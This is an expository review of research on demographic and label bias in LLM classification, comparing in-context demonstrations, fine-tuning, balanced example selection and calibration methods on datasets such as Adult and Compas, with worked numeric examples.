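A model given ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of examples treated the groups as unequally as GPT-4o-mini did with 16 randomly chosen demonstrations. Unequal treatment averaged about 0.165 over the six tasks for both, but the fine-tuned model's accuracy was about 10 points higher.

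On Adult, the fine-tuned model's difference between the sexes (0.168) is close to the 0.181 that conventional classifiers reached on the same data without correction. On Compas, its difference between races (0.432) is well above the conventional classifiers' 0.287. GPT-4o-mini had a difference of 0.608 on this task with no examples, so fine-tuning may have removed only part of a bias the model already had. The starting model also matters, because Qwen2.5-7B ended up at 0.229 after the same ordinary fine-tuning.

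A difference of 0.432 is also much larger than the 12-point gap between the races' reoffending rates in Chouldechova's data. A model can widen such a gap even if its probabilities are right. Suppose its only information about defendants is their race, so it gives everyone in a group that group's reoffending rate, 51% or 39%. At the 50% threshold, it would label everyone in the first group a reoffender and nobody in the second, a gap of 100 points. More evidence about each person reduces the effect but doesn't always remove it.

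The comparison with in-context learning is unequal because fine-tuning used far more examples, and the in-context figures come only from GPT-4o-mini, while the headline reduction also includes Qwen. For fine-tuning, Li and colleagues split the data into training and test sets once and repeated only the test, so their results don't show how much a different training sample would change the disparity.

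### Demonstrations, flipped labels and fine-tuning in GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues compared the methods in GPT-3.5, an older model. They tried it with no examples, with 50 randomly chosen demonstrations, with the same kind of demonstrations but opposite labels, and after fine-tuning on the whole training set. In this table, a negative number means that women (in Adult) or Black defendants (in Compas) got the favourable prediction less often:

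| Method | Adult: parity difference | Adult: equal opportunity difference | Compas: parity difference | Compas: equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.399 | −0.483 | −0.423 | −0.334 |
| 50 demonstrations | −0.257 | −0.271 | −0.252 | −0.214 |
| 50 with flipped labels | −0.148 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.190 | −0.137 | −0.193 | −0.148 |

Fine-tuning reduced the disparities more than ordinary demonstrations did. The paper gives the equal opportunity difference on the Adult dataset after fine-tuning as 0.0714, which would be better than a small neural network's 0.123. But the rates in its results, 47.6% for women and 61.3% for men, differ by 0.137, which is slightly worse than the neural network.

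On German Credit, by contrast, fine-tuning produced more bias than demonstrations did. The parity difference rose from 0.011 with demonstrations to 0.087 after fine-tuning, and the equal opportunity difference rose from 0.003 to 0.141, both in favour of women. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was below 60% for both sexes, so it had learned little that could justify these differences.

Flipping the labels reversed the gap between the sexes in the Adult demonstrations, so that women appeared to have high incomes more often than men. This offset most of the model's existing bias, but accuracy on Adult fell to 68% for women and 61% for men, and accuracy on Compas fell below 50% for both groups. Flipping also changed the label mix by making high incomes common. The share of women whom the model predicted to have a high income rose from 8% to 40%, so reversing the gap was not the only cause of the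 smaller disparity.

Flipped labels can also test how well each method overrides what a model has already learned. In one task in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the model had to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but answer "no" if it does and "yes" if it doesn't. In-context learning did very poorly on this reversed task. Fine-tuned models did much better, especially when their training prompts also included demonstrations. Fine-tuning may therefore be better at correcting errors a model has already learned, but it can also teach new ones more thoroughly.

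Liu and colleagues also tried to make fine-tuning fairer by equalising the group sizes, either repeating records from the smaller group or deleting some from the larger one. On Adult, repeating records increased the parity difference from 0.190 to 0.229, and deleting records increased it to 0.200. On Compas, repeating records increased it from 0.193 to 0.212, while deleting records reduced it to 0.150.

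A likely reason for these weak results is that equalising the group mix doesn't change the gap in outcomes between groups. For example, repeating every woman's record doubles the number of women but leaves the share of them with high incomes the same.

### A small fine-tune with mixed results

Reif and Schwartz tested fine-tuning at a much smaller scale, with 16 training examples per task. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA replaces it with

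*W* + (α/*r*) × *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table with *r* columns and *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and an *r* of 64, the value they used, *B* and *A* together have about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The constant α controls the strength of the addition.

They applied this to Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, with zero, eight or 16 demonstrations in the prompt. Performance improved considerably. RSD, their measure of uneven accuracy across labels, fell in every setting but stayed fairly high. BiasScore, their measure based on average probabilities, got noticeably worse.

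BiasScore and RSD can move in opposite directions when a model becomes more confident. Suppose a model initially gives good loans an average approval probability of 0.56 and bad loans 0.52, and approves all of them. Its BiasScore is only 0.04, but its RSD is 1. After fine-tuning, it gives every good loan a probability of 0.99, 60% of the bad loans 0.05, and the rest 0.95. It now rejects most bad loans, so its RSD falls to 0.25. But its average approval probability rises to 0.70, which raises its BiasScore to 0.20.

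The fine-tuned model is better if the bank acts only on the verdicts, but its confident mistakes could be costly if the bank uses the probabilities to set interest rates. The experiment measures the label bias that remains after ordinary fine-tuning and does not vary the label mix of the 16 training examples.

### Learning and unlearning a bias about length

An irrelevant feature, such as the length of a text, can also bias a model's decisions. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether models learn a length bias from a prompt and whether a prompt can remove it after fine-tuning. They used seven tasks with two labels each and five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights.

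Each prompt had eight examples of each label, but all the examples of one label were among the shortest in the dataset, and all the examples of the other were among the longest. If we treat short and long texts as two groups, the group outcome gap is 1. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on 200 examples with the same pattern.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning both taught the models to associate length with the label. Accuracy fell on test cases whose length did not match the examples of their label. In context, the bias generally appeared with about eight demonstrations and grew with more. On one dataset, a difference of about three words between the labels' average lengths was enough to cause the bias. Bias did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

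Schoch and Ji then gave the fine-tuned, biased models 16 demonstrations. When they chose these at random, so that length no longer predicted the label, the length bias largely disappeared. When they chose examples with the opposite pattern, the bias reversed to match the prompt rather than settling at a neutral point.

So 16 demonstrations could outweigh a pattern learned from 200 training examples. This is encouraging for anyone who has to use a biased fine-tuned model, but it also means a skewed prompt can undo careful training. For example, if a bank balances its training data but then adds a few convenient examples to the prompt, the model's decisions may reflect the bias in those examples.

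Length is an easy case because the models had little reason to associate it with either label before the experiment. Biases about people usually come from the original training. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B's biases with demonstrations had a correlation of at least 0.90 with its built-in ones, regardless of how many demonstrations the prompt contained or whether they followed stereotypes. The correlation reflects the pattern of biases and not their size, so it would be 1 even if every bias shrank by half. Demonstrations against the stereotype could reduce bias, so a prompt may weaken biases from the original training without changing their pattern much.

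### How lasting, visible and reversible the bias is

Skewed demonstrations affect only the requests that include them, while skewed fine-tuning data affects every request to the new model and sometimes carries over to tasks the data did not cover. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) compared a model fine-tuned to detect toxic text with one fine-tuned to sort film reviews into positive and negative. On shopping reviews, the toxicity model answered "neutral" more often. The researchers also raised the share of negative reviews in one training set from about 20% to 50%, and the effect varied across other tasks. A bank's loan model could therefore carry over a preference for some answers if the bank reused it to sort complaints, although this study did not test decisions about people.

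Anyone who can read a prompt can count the labels and groups in its examples. An auditor can't get those counts from a fine-tuned model's weights, and so needs the training data or has to test the model on many cases. But a customer who uses a lender's website sees neither the prompt nor the weights, and an agent that keeps adding memories to its own prompt can be hard to inspect even for its owner.

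Prompts are also easier to repair, since replacing the examples takes effect at the next request. With LoRA, the bank can remove the added weights and get the original model back, but it loses everything useful the model learned about loans. To remove only the skew, it has to correct the data and train again. In Li and colleagues' experiments, each round of fine-tuning took about an hour and cost $8.32 on average. Retraining a small model is therefore inexpensive, and probably easier than finding out what to correct in the data.

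Fine-tuning is easier to audit in one respect. The weights stay the same from one applicant to the next, so a test of the model applies to all its later decisions as long as the prompt doesn't change. Many systems choose new demonstrations for the prompt in each case, as Liu and colleagues did with their 50 random examples. Two applicants with identical files may get different verdicts because the system drew different examples, so an audit has to cover how the system chooses examples as well as the model.

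## Do balanced examples make decisions fair?

There are good reasons to balance the examples. With equal numbers of each label, every label appears and the model has no majority label to favour. If each group also has the same share of favourable outcomes, the examples contain no gap between groups for the model to copy. Balancing takes almost no effort and works with models whose weights are secret. In *DecodingTrust*, 16 examples with no income gap between the sexes removed most of the imbalance in GPT-4's errors.

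But balancing can remove only the bias that comes from the mix. The model may have learned other biases in training, and examples with equal outcome rates can still differ in other ways that matter. GPT-4o, for instance, came to predict malignancy more often for dark skin even though the examples in its prompt had the same malignancy rate for both skin-tone groups. An even label mix can also mislead the model about the base rate. If half the people in the prompt have high incomes but only a quarter of the population does, the model may predict high incomes too often.

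### Three prompts for predicting income

Hu and colleagues studied how the mix of demonstrations affects fairness on the Adult dataset, with women as the minority group. They compared three mixes:

| Mix | People in the examples | Income labels |
|---|---|---|
| S1, balanced | half women, half men | half high, half low |
| S2 | women only | half high, half low |
| S3 | women only | all the same |

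With GPT-3.5, the balanced prompt gave fairer predictions than a prompt with no examples, and the prompts with only women gave slightly fairer ones than the balanced prompt. The result for S2 is plausible because a prompt without men can't show a gap between the sexes, and half of the women in it have high incomes, a much larger share than in the data.

S3 is harder to interpret because the paper describes it inconsistently. The formula and discussion imply that every woman in the S3 examples has a low income, but a table and a figure show them all with high incomes. Li and colleagues, who later reused the three mixes, define S3 as all favourable, which on Adult means high incomes. The two versions would teach a model opposite associations between women and income. Either could lower the statistical parity difference if it led the model to give nearly everyone the same answer, so we can't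 tell from a good fairness score which version Hu and colleagues used.

Hu and colleagues also flipped the gender or the income label in some demonstrations. Changing only one of these helps separate the effect of who is in an example from the effect of the outcome it shows. Li and colleagues' label-flipping test suggests that the outcome strongly affects newer models' decisions. On Compas, flipping labels reduced GPT-4o-mini's parity difference between races from 0.393 with ordinary random examples to 0.235, but accuracy fell from 63% to 44%, which is worse than random guessing. On Adult, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 54%.

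### Two meanings of "balanced"

Hu and colleagues' balanced prompt has no group outcome gap because it balances each combination of sex and income. Li and colleagues balance only the totals, so a gap is still possible.

Their rule can even widen the gap that was in the data. Suppose one in three men and one in nine women in a dataset have high incomes, a difference of 22 percentage points. Someone draws sets of 16 people at random and keeps only those with eight men, eight women and eight high incomes. If *a* is the number of men with high incomes, the chance of each value among the sets that remain is proportional to

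C(8, *a*)² × 4^*a*

where C(8, *a*) is the number of ways to choose *a* people from eight. The 4 is the odds ratio, the men's odds of a high income (1/2) divided by the women's (1/8). The average of *a* works out at 5.4, so the typical set has high incomes for 68% of its men and 32% of its women. The gap has grown from 22 to 36 points, and only 14% of the sets have no gap at all.

This happens because the extra high-income examples needed to reach half come mostly from the group that already has more of them. Choosing examples separately for each combination of group and label avoids the problem.

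### Six tasks with 16 examples

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on people drawn at random from Adult, Compas and Credit, so that the test data had the same imbalances as the full datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples, and each result is an average of three runs with different splits of the data. These are the statistical parity differences, with accuracy in the last two columns:

| Task | No examples | Random | Balanced | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, balanced |
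|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.156 | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Adult, race | 0.213 | 0.124 | 0.151 | 78.9% | 76.4% |
| Compas, sex | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.015 | 59.1% | 64.0% |
| Compas, race | 0.608 | 0.393 | 0.551 | 63.0% | 60.8% |
| Credit, sex | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| Credit, age | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 67.4% | 67.9% |

Balanced examples did better than no examples on five of the six tasks, and random examples also did better on five. Balanced examples reduced the disparity compared with random ones on only two tasks, and the average disparity over all six is nearly the same, at 0.165 for random and 0.161 for balanced. The equal opportunity difference averages 0.165 for both. Most of the improvement over a prompt without examples therefore seems to come from having examples at all.

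Balancing had both its best and its worst result on Compas. It cut the disparity between the sexes from 0.213 to 0.015 but raised the disparity between races from 0.393 to 0.551. The label mix probably didn't cause either change, because nearly half of the defendants in Chouldechova's data reoffended, so a random draw already has a fairly even mix. The cause could instead be the group mix, the gap inside each set, or which 16 people the researchers happened to draw.

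Chance could easily account for the smaller differences in the table. In the main experiment, balanced examples did worse on both Adult tasks. When Li and colleagues repeated the tests on samples of 512 people, also drawn at random, balanced examples did better on both, with 0.132 against 0.152 for sex and 0.104 against 0.121 for race.

The advantage of showing only the disadvantaged group appeared only on Adult. On both Adult tasks, 16 favourable examples from that group gave GPT-4o-mini a lower disparity than a balanced prompt, 0.128 for sex and 0.076 for race. On the other four tasks, the disparity was higher than with a balanced prompt, although the difference was tiny on Compas by race. Hu and colleagues' finding may therefore partly reflect the dataset.

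### Fairer by one measure, less fair by another

Li and colleagues also tested four newer models on Adult. The results by race show a consistent pattern. Each cell gives the value with random examples and then with balanced ones:

| Model | Predicted "high income" | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% → 33% | 0.141 → 0.174 | 0.189 → 0.107 | 0.071 → 0.119 |
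| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 22% → 40% | 0.130 → 0.163 | 0.139 → 0.069 | 0.069 → 0.119 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 24% → 37% | 0.122 → 0.163 | 0.096 → 0.067 | 0.068 → 0.121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% → 26% | 0.125 → 0.140 | 0.117 → 0.111 | 0.061 → 0.077 |

In all four, balancing raised the parity difference and lowered the equal opportunity difference, so whether balancing appears to make decisions fairer depends on which difference you measure.

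The first and last columns follow from other figures that Li and colleagues report, and they explain the pattern. About a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes. If *T* is the share of high earners a model identifies correctly and *N* the share of low earners, then

accuracy = 0.25*T* + 0.75*N*

average recall = (*T* + *N*)/2

Solving these two equations gives *T* and *N*, and the share of people predicted to have a high income is then 0.25*T* + 0.75(1 − *N*). Random examples tend to contain the true share of high incomes, while balanced examples contain twice that share. The predicted share also rose with balanced examples, from 21% to 33% for GPT-5. Gemini's predicted share and fairness scores changed the least.

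Balancing the examples raised the false positive gap in every model. This gap is the difference between the groups in how often the model wrongly predicts a high income for a low earner. Li and colleagues report the average of this gap and the equal opportunity difference, so the gap is twice that average minus the equal opportunity difference.

So the models recognised high earners more equally across races, but they also gave more low earners the favourable label by mistake, and they did so less equally. In a group where a share *p* of the people have high incomes,

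favourable predictions = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

Because most people in the Adult dataset have low incomes, the second term has more weight, and the statistical parity difference rose. Accuracy also fell in all four models, from 82.7% to 79.7% in GPT-5 and from 81.9% to 74.5% in Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Which result matters more depends on the decision. The balanced prompt is an improvement if the aim is to stop a bank from overlooking creditworthy people in a disadvantaged group. But more mistaken approvals do serious harm if they leave people with debts they can't repay, even though the bank recorded those approvals as favourable.

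Qwen3-Max-Thinking's predictions shifted the most, even though it reasons before it answers. There is little other evidence on reasoning models, and this result is only suggestive because the balanced prompt changed the group mix as well as the label mix.

A one-sided prompt had less predictable effects. When all 16 examples were high earners from disadvantaged racial groups, the share of "high income" predictions rose from 40% with balanced examples to 47% in Qwen3-Max-Thinking and barely changed in GPT-5. In GPT-4o-mini it fell from 33% to 20%, the opposite of what majority label bias would cause. One guess is that GPT-4o-mini treated the high earners in the prompt as a standard that others failed to meet.

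### Searching for a better set

Many sets of 16 satisfy the same quotas. Hu and colleagues developed a method called Fairness via Clustering-Genetic, or FCG, to choose among them. It first groups the training records into clusters of similar people and keeps representative records, which leaves a smaller but varied pool. It then builds candidate sets from the pool and scores them on predictive performance and fairness. Over several rounds, a genetic search forms new sets from earlier ones, favouring those that scored well.

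Li and colleagues used FCG to build sets with each of the three mixes. The balanced sets had an average parity difference of 0.083 over the six tasks, about half the 0.161 of ordinary balanced examples. On Compas by race, they reduced the difference from 0.551 to 0.155.

Part of this improvement comes from the model making fewer favourable predictions. On Adult by sex, the accuracy and recall figures imply that GPT-4o-mini predicted a high income for only 11% of people with the balanced FCG set, compared with 29% with ordinary balanced examples. When so few people get the favourable label, the difference between two groups can't be very large. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.7% because most people in Adult have low incomes, but average recall fell from 0.732 to 0.663. On Compas by race, average recall was only 0.563, not far above the 0.5 a model would score by giving everyone the same answer.

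The search also failed with one mix. When FCG used examples only from the disadvantaged group, with both labels, the parity difference on Compas by race was 0.609, almost the same as with no examples. FCG also needs a stock of labelled records to search and to score candidates on, so it is of little use to people with hardly any data, who need in-context learning most.

### How balanced test sets flattered the results

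Hu and colleagues measured fairness on 512 people from the Adult dataset, chosen so that sex and income were evenly balanced. To test how much this balancing matters, Li and colleagues ran the same methods on balanced samples of 512 and on random ones. Averaged over eight methods that put examples in the prompt, the parity difference rose 138.4%, from about 0.054 to 0.128, when they switched to random samples.

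The balanced samples also made the benefit of balanced examples look larger:

| Test | Sample | No examples | Balanced examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | balanced | 0.143 | 0.035 | 76% |
| Adult, sex | random | 0.258 | 0.132 | 49% |
| Adult, race | balanced | 0.175 | 0.043 | 75% |
| Adult, race | random | 0.192 | 0.104 | 46% |

The method removed about half of the disparity on data that resembles the population, less than the three quarters a reader would expect from the balanced results.

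Li and colleagues conclude that balanced tests can be misleading about how a method will work in practice. They are right, but the 138.4% rise doesn't mean the models made that many more unfair mistakes, because even a perfect model would have a parity difference above zero on a random sample.

The equal opportunity difference, which doesn't have this problem, rose by 49.7% across the two tasks. It fell slightly in the task that compared sexes, from an average of 0.086 to 0.080, but more than doubled in the one that compared races, from 0.076 to 0.162.

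Some of the increase by race may be noise. Li and colleagues take the absolute value of each difference, so random errors in either direction make a model look less fair. Suppose a random sample contains only 12 high earners from the smaller racial group, and the model correctly identifies 60% of high earners in both groups. Chance alone would produce an average difference of more than 10 points. In a balanced sample with 128 high earners per group, it would produce about 5. A balanced test therefore measures errors in small groups more precisely, but predicting what will happen when a bank deploys the model requires a large natural sample.

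### Balancing examples for text tasks

*Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on three text tasks, which are more usual for a language model than income tables. The models had to name a person's occupation from a biography, decide whether a tweet was happy or sad, and judge whether a post was toxic. The demographic groups were men and women in the biographies, African-American and Standard American English in the tweets, and the racial group that each post targeted in the toxicity task.

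The researchers gave the models ten examples, chosen in several ways. Their "representative" method draws equal numbers from each group but does not control the labels. These are the average differences in recall between groups, in percentage points:

| Task | No examples | Random | Balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 13.4 | 21.1 | 17.8 |
| Occupations | 5.2 | 11.8 | 10.4 |
| Tweets | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

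Balancing the groups in the examples helped a little on two tasks and hurt slightly on the third. Random examples improved performance about 70% of the time but made fairness worse about 60% of the time.

The small gaps without examples are misleading, because several models could barely do the tasks. Without examples, Alpaca-7B had an F1 score of only 2.3 out of 100 on occupations. Its gap was just 0.2 points because it was wrong about nearly everyone. With ten random examples, its F1 score rose to 76.7 and the gap to 21.8.

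The four models that Aguirre and colleagues single out as the best performers are therefore more informative. Group-balanced examples gave a smaller gap than random ones in five of the 12 combinations of model and task, and a larger gap in seven. Balancing made the gap slightly larger on all three tasks for GPT-3.5 and Flan-UL2, but smaller on all three for Llama-2-13B-chat. These results follow no general rule, as the researchers also conclude.

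One reason may be that ten examples can't cover the occupations task. Its eight occupations and two genders make 16 combinations, so at least six have no example. Even in a prompt with five women and five men, every dentist could be a man and every teacher a woman.

Aguirre and colleagues also tried examples from the same group as the person being judged. They expected this to improve fairness, but it was the least successful approach overall. Choosing the examples whose text was most similar to the case worked better and gave the best compromise between performance and fairness. About 80% of those examples also came from the same group, so the benefit seems to come from similar content rather than from group membership alone.

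*Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) presents FADS, a method that selects example medical images similar to the patient's case while keeping demographic groups balanced. FADS reduced the disparity between groups compared with choosing by similarity alone, and a larger pool of candidates helped further. That makes sense, because a small hospital's pool may lack a close match from some groups, and the hospital would then have to give up either balance or similarity.

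### Equal numbers of each label

The case for balancing is stronger when the goal is to recognise a rare label. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested Class-few-shot, a method that gives every label the same number of examples. They compared it with random selection of the same total number of examples in two Llama models and a Mixtral model.

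Their most uneven dataset sorts tweets into anger, sadness, joy and optimism, and only 9% of its test tweets are optimistic. If the pool of examples has the same share, a random draw of four contains no optimistic tweet 69% of the time, and a draw of 12 contains none 34% of the time. Balancing guarantees that the label appears. These are the F1 scores for optimism:

| Model | Random selection | Balanced, random order | Balanced, rare label last |
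|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.637 |

Szczęsny and colleagues summarise the gain as about five points. Balancing alone gave an average gain of about four points, and also putting the optimistic examples last, where recency bias favours them, raised it to five. The largest model gained the least.

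The study measures how well models recognise each label but doesn't examine demographic groups. If a bank's rare label is "default", balancing the examples might help the model spot defaulters in general but still leave it better at spotting them in one group than in another.

### Balance in much larger sets

Balancing improved fairness only marginally in a test with thousands of examples, where one odd case matters less than it does among sixteen. Kenfack and colleagues gave the tabular model TabPFN up to 10,000 records at a time from eight datasets, and randomly removed people from the larger group until both groups were the same size.

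They suggest that the remaining disparity comes from other sources, such as historical bias in the recorded outcomes. As with fine-tuning data, making the groups the same size does not change the gap in outcomes between them. Some of the datasets were also nearly balanced already. In the income data, the larger group made up only about 53% of the people.

Kenfack and colleagues got better results by selecting examples whose group is hard to guess. A separate model predicts each person's group from the other columns and returns a set of possible answers that should contain the true one 95% of the time. A record goes into the prompt only if its set contains both groups. On Adult, this lowered TabPFN's parity difference from 0.170 to 0.055 and its equal opportunity difference from 0.088 to 0.039, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%.

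They compare this with Hu and colleagues' result for GPT-3.5, which had a parity difference of 0.066, an equal opportunity difference of 0.109 and an accuracy of 77.9%. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues used a balanced test set. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that the GPT-3.5 parity figure would be higher on natural data.

A balanced set can also be a poor sample in other respects. *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets* (Abdullah, 2026) studied which sets of examples make TabPFN accurate on 15 small datasets. With 16 examples, performance depended heavily on which ones were drawn. Across 20 random sets from a diabetes dataset, the AUC ranged from 0.503, which is no better than guessing, to 0.839. This variation shrank on every dataset as the sets got larger.

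Abdullah then built sets of 128 examples whose average values closely matched those of the full data. On the diabetes data, the AUC fell from 0.859 with random examples to 0.488 with these sets. The procedure had chosen people close to the average, so the examples included hardly anyone unusual. In a statistical model of 945 constructed sets, the variety of the examples predicted accuracy, but a close match to the averages did not. However, when Abdullah analysed the 15 datasets one by one, variety had a positive effect on only nine.

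Filling quotas with typical examples could therefore leave out the people for whom examples would help a model most, even if the prompt included eight men and eight women with the right mix of outcomes. Slower selection methods may not help with that. Examples chosen by clustering worked about as well as randomly chosen ones, but choosing them took roughly 700 times as long (0.22 seconds instead of 0.0003). FCG also begins with clustering, so this result raises some doubt about how much that step contributes. But Abdullah measured only accuracy, and TabPFN may respond to its examples differently from a language model.

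Repeating records is another way to fill a quota when one group has too few. On 13 of Abdullah's datasets, duplicating up to 70% of the examples changed the AUC by no more than about 1.5 points. On data about blood donors, where the columns predict the outcome poorly, the AUC fell from 0.686 to 0.583. Duplication is therefore riskiest when the columns are weak predictors, which may be the case for loan repayment.

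### When balancing helps, does nothing or harms

Balancing helps most when an unbalanced selection would leave out some kinds of example. If only 9% of cases have a particular label, or if the prompt has no favourable outcomes for a small group, adding those examples gives the model information it would otherwise lack. Balancing should also help when the gap between groups in the examples is an accident of selection, provided that it covers each combination of group and outcome.

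Balancing the examples does little when they were already close to even, or when the bias has another source. If a model learned in training to associate women with low incomes, a prompt with eight women and eight men doesn't remove that association. Pruning a prompt's examples to equalize outcome rates still left Qwen-70B generating records with a large racial disparity.

Balancing does harm when the even mix misrepresents the population and the model's predictions follow it. With balanced examples, the newer models in Li and colleagues' tests predicted too many high incomes, made more mistakes, and showed a larger parity difference, although they treated actual high earners more equally. A bank could instead use examples that match the true rates, but these would again contain any gap that exists between the groups.

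A short prompt also limits how many groups can be balanced. With two sexes, five racial groups and two outcomes, there are 20 combinations, so a prompt with 16 examples can't include even one of each. Adding three age bands raises the number to 60. Whoever writes the prompt has to choose which groups to balance, and the model may still treat the others unequally.

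## What else reduces the bias?

A bank can also leave the examples as they are and correct the model's output, which is called calibration. The bank estimates how strongly the prompt favours each label regardless of the applicant, then adjusts the model's probabilities for every applicant to cancel that bias.

### Calibration step by step

Zhao and colleagues' version, contextual calibration, keeps the instructions and demonstrations but replaces the applicant's file with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Suppose the model then gives "approve" 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3. There is no applicant to judge, so these figures should reflect only the prompt and the model's own habits. A real applicant gets 0.6 and 0.4, which would normally mean approval. Dividing each figure by the matching one for the empty input gives

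approve: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857

refuse: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333

"Refuse" is now larger, so the answer flips. The corrected probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.39 for approval and 0.61 for refusal. With two labels, this correction is the same as raising the approval threshold from 50% to 70%.

The method works only if the empty input is neutral. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found a case where neutral text fails to reveal most of the bias. They asked GPT-J whether tweets were hateful. The model showed no preference for either label when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets, although the dataset had nearly as many neutral tweets as hateful ones. Their domain-context calibration therefore builds 20 strings of random words from the task's texts and averages the model's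 probabilities over them.

Random words can also give a misleading estimate of the bias. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, so the model is more likely to answer "yes". On this task, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81% to 57%, and domain-context calibration lowered it to 66%. Batch calibration avoids artificial inputs by averaging the model's probabilities over the real cases to be decided.

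Reif and Schwartz use the demonstrations instead. Their leave-one-out calibration removes one demonstration from the prompt, has the model judge it using the others, and repeats this for each demonstration. It then averages the probabilities within each label before averaging across labels. Suppose a prompt has six approvals, with an average approval probability of 0.85, and two refusals, with an average of 0.65. A plain average over all eight is 0.80, partly because most of these applicants deserved approval. Averaging by label gives 0.75, which is a better estimate of the model's preference for approval.

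| Method | Source of the estimate | Extra data | Extra model calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | inputs without content | none | one per input |
| Domain-context | random words from the task | unlabelled texts | 20 |
| Batch | real cases awaiting a decision | about ten unlabelled cases | none |
| Leave-one-out | the demonstrations | none | one per demonstration |

All four methods need the model's label probabilities. They address label bias from any source, including the label mix, the order of the examples and the model's original training. Each estimate of the bias applies to only one prompt, so a system that picks new examples for every applicant needs a new estimate each time.

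### When calibration helps and when it adds bias

Fei and colleagues compared contextual and domain-context calibration on 24 datasets. The two methods differed most on tasks whose vocabulary favoured one label. On three such tweet datasets, GPT-3 with eight demonstrations averaged an F1 score of 47.4 without calibration, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with domain-context calibration. With no demonstrations, contextual calibration cut GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9.

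Zhou and colleagues added batch calibration to the comparison, using 13 tasks and one demonstration per label. These are the average accuracies:

| Calibration | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Reif and Schwartz compared calibration methods on BiasScore and RSD as well as performance. On their 279 tasks, contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models and sometimes in base models. Domain-context calibration often helped, especially with few or no demonstrations, but it mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suggest that instruction-tuned models rarely saw nonsense inputs in training, so their responses to such inputs are poor predictors of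 how they treat real cases.

With eight or 16 demonstrations, leave-one-out calibration did much better than both. It performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on 16 examples, with less bias on both measures. However, considerable unevenness between labels remained, and the comparison did not include batch calibration.

The method will also likely work poorly on the most uneven prompts. If seven of eight demonstrations are approvals, removing the only refusal leaves a prompt with no refusals. Liu's dog and cat experiment showed that a model can behave very differently on such prompts, so the estimate for the refusal label would come from a much more biased prompt than the one in use. If a label has no demonstrations in the original prompt, there is nothing to average for it.

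### Learning the correction from the examples

The corrections so far add the same amount to every applicant's log-odds. That can't help a model that ranks applicants badly. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, also let the correction stretch, shrink or reverse the log-odds:

corrected log-odds = *w* × original log-odds + *b*

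Contextual and batch calibration in effect fix *w* at 1 and estimate only *b*. A *w* of 0.5 makes an overconfident model's predictions less confident, and a negative *w* reverses its ranking. To find *w* and *b*, the method repeatedly splits the demonstrations, keeping some in the prompt and having the model predict the known labels of the rest. A logistic regression then fits the correction to these results. Because the regression can easily overfit to a few examples, the method also limits how far the correction can depart from the original output and penalises corrections that give different answers when the demonstrations change.

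In tests on nine datasets with three models of about 7 billion weights, this supervised calibration raised average F1 by 11.1 points over no calibration and by 7.1 over batch calibration. In one extreme case, Qwen2-7B sorted film reviews into five grades with 24% accuracy. Other calibration methods reached 25%, while supervised calibration reached 44%, partly by learning a *w* of −0.19 for telling "negative" from "very negative". The results of supervised calibration also varied more than those of the other methods.

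Gundem and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are a random sample of real cases. As with fine-tuning, fitting *b* pulls the average predicted probability of a label towards that label's share of the examples. If 14 of 16 demonstrations are approvals, the correction pulls the average probability of approval towards 14 in 16, whereas the other methods are meant to cancel the preference for approvals. Supervised calibration therefore suits a random sample but could reinforce the bias in a hand-picked set.

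### Erasing a true base rate

Cancelling the preference is a mistake if the preference is correct. Suppose a model gives 100 applicants a 95% chance of repaying and another 100 a 65% chance, and both figures are exactly right. It approves all 200, and 160 of them repay. The average probability is 0.80, so batch calibration treats 0.80 as a bias and raises the approval threshold to that level. The model now refuses the second hundred, 65 of whom would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 40 to 70.

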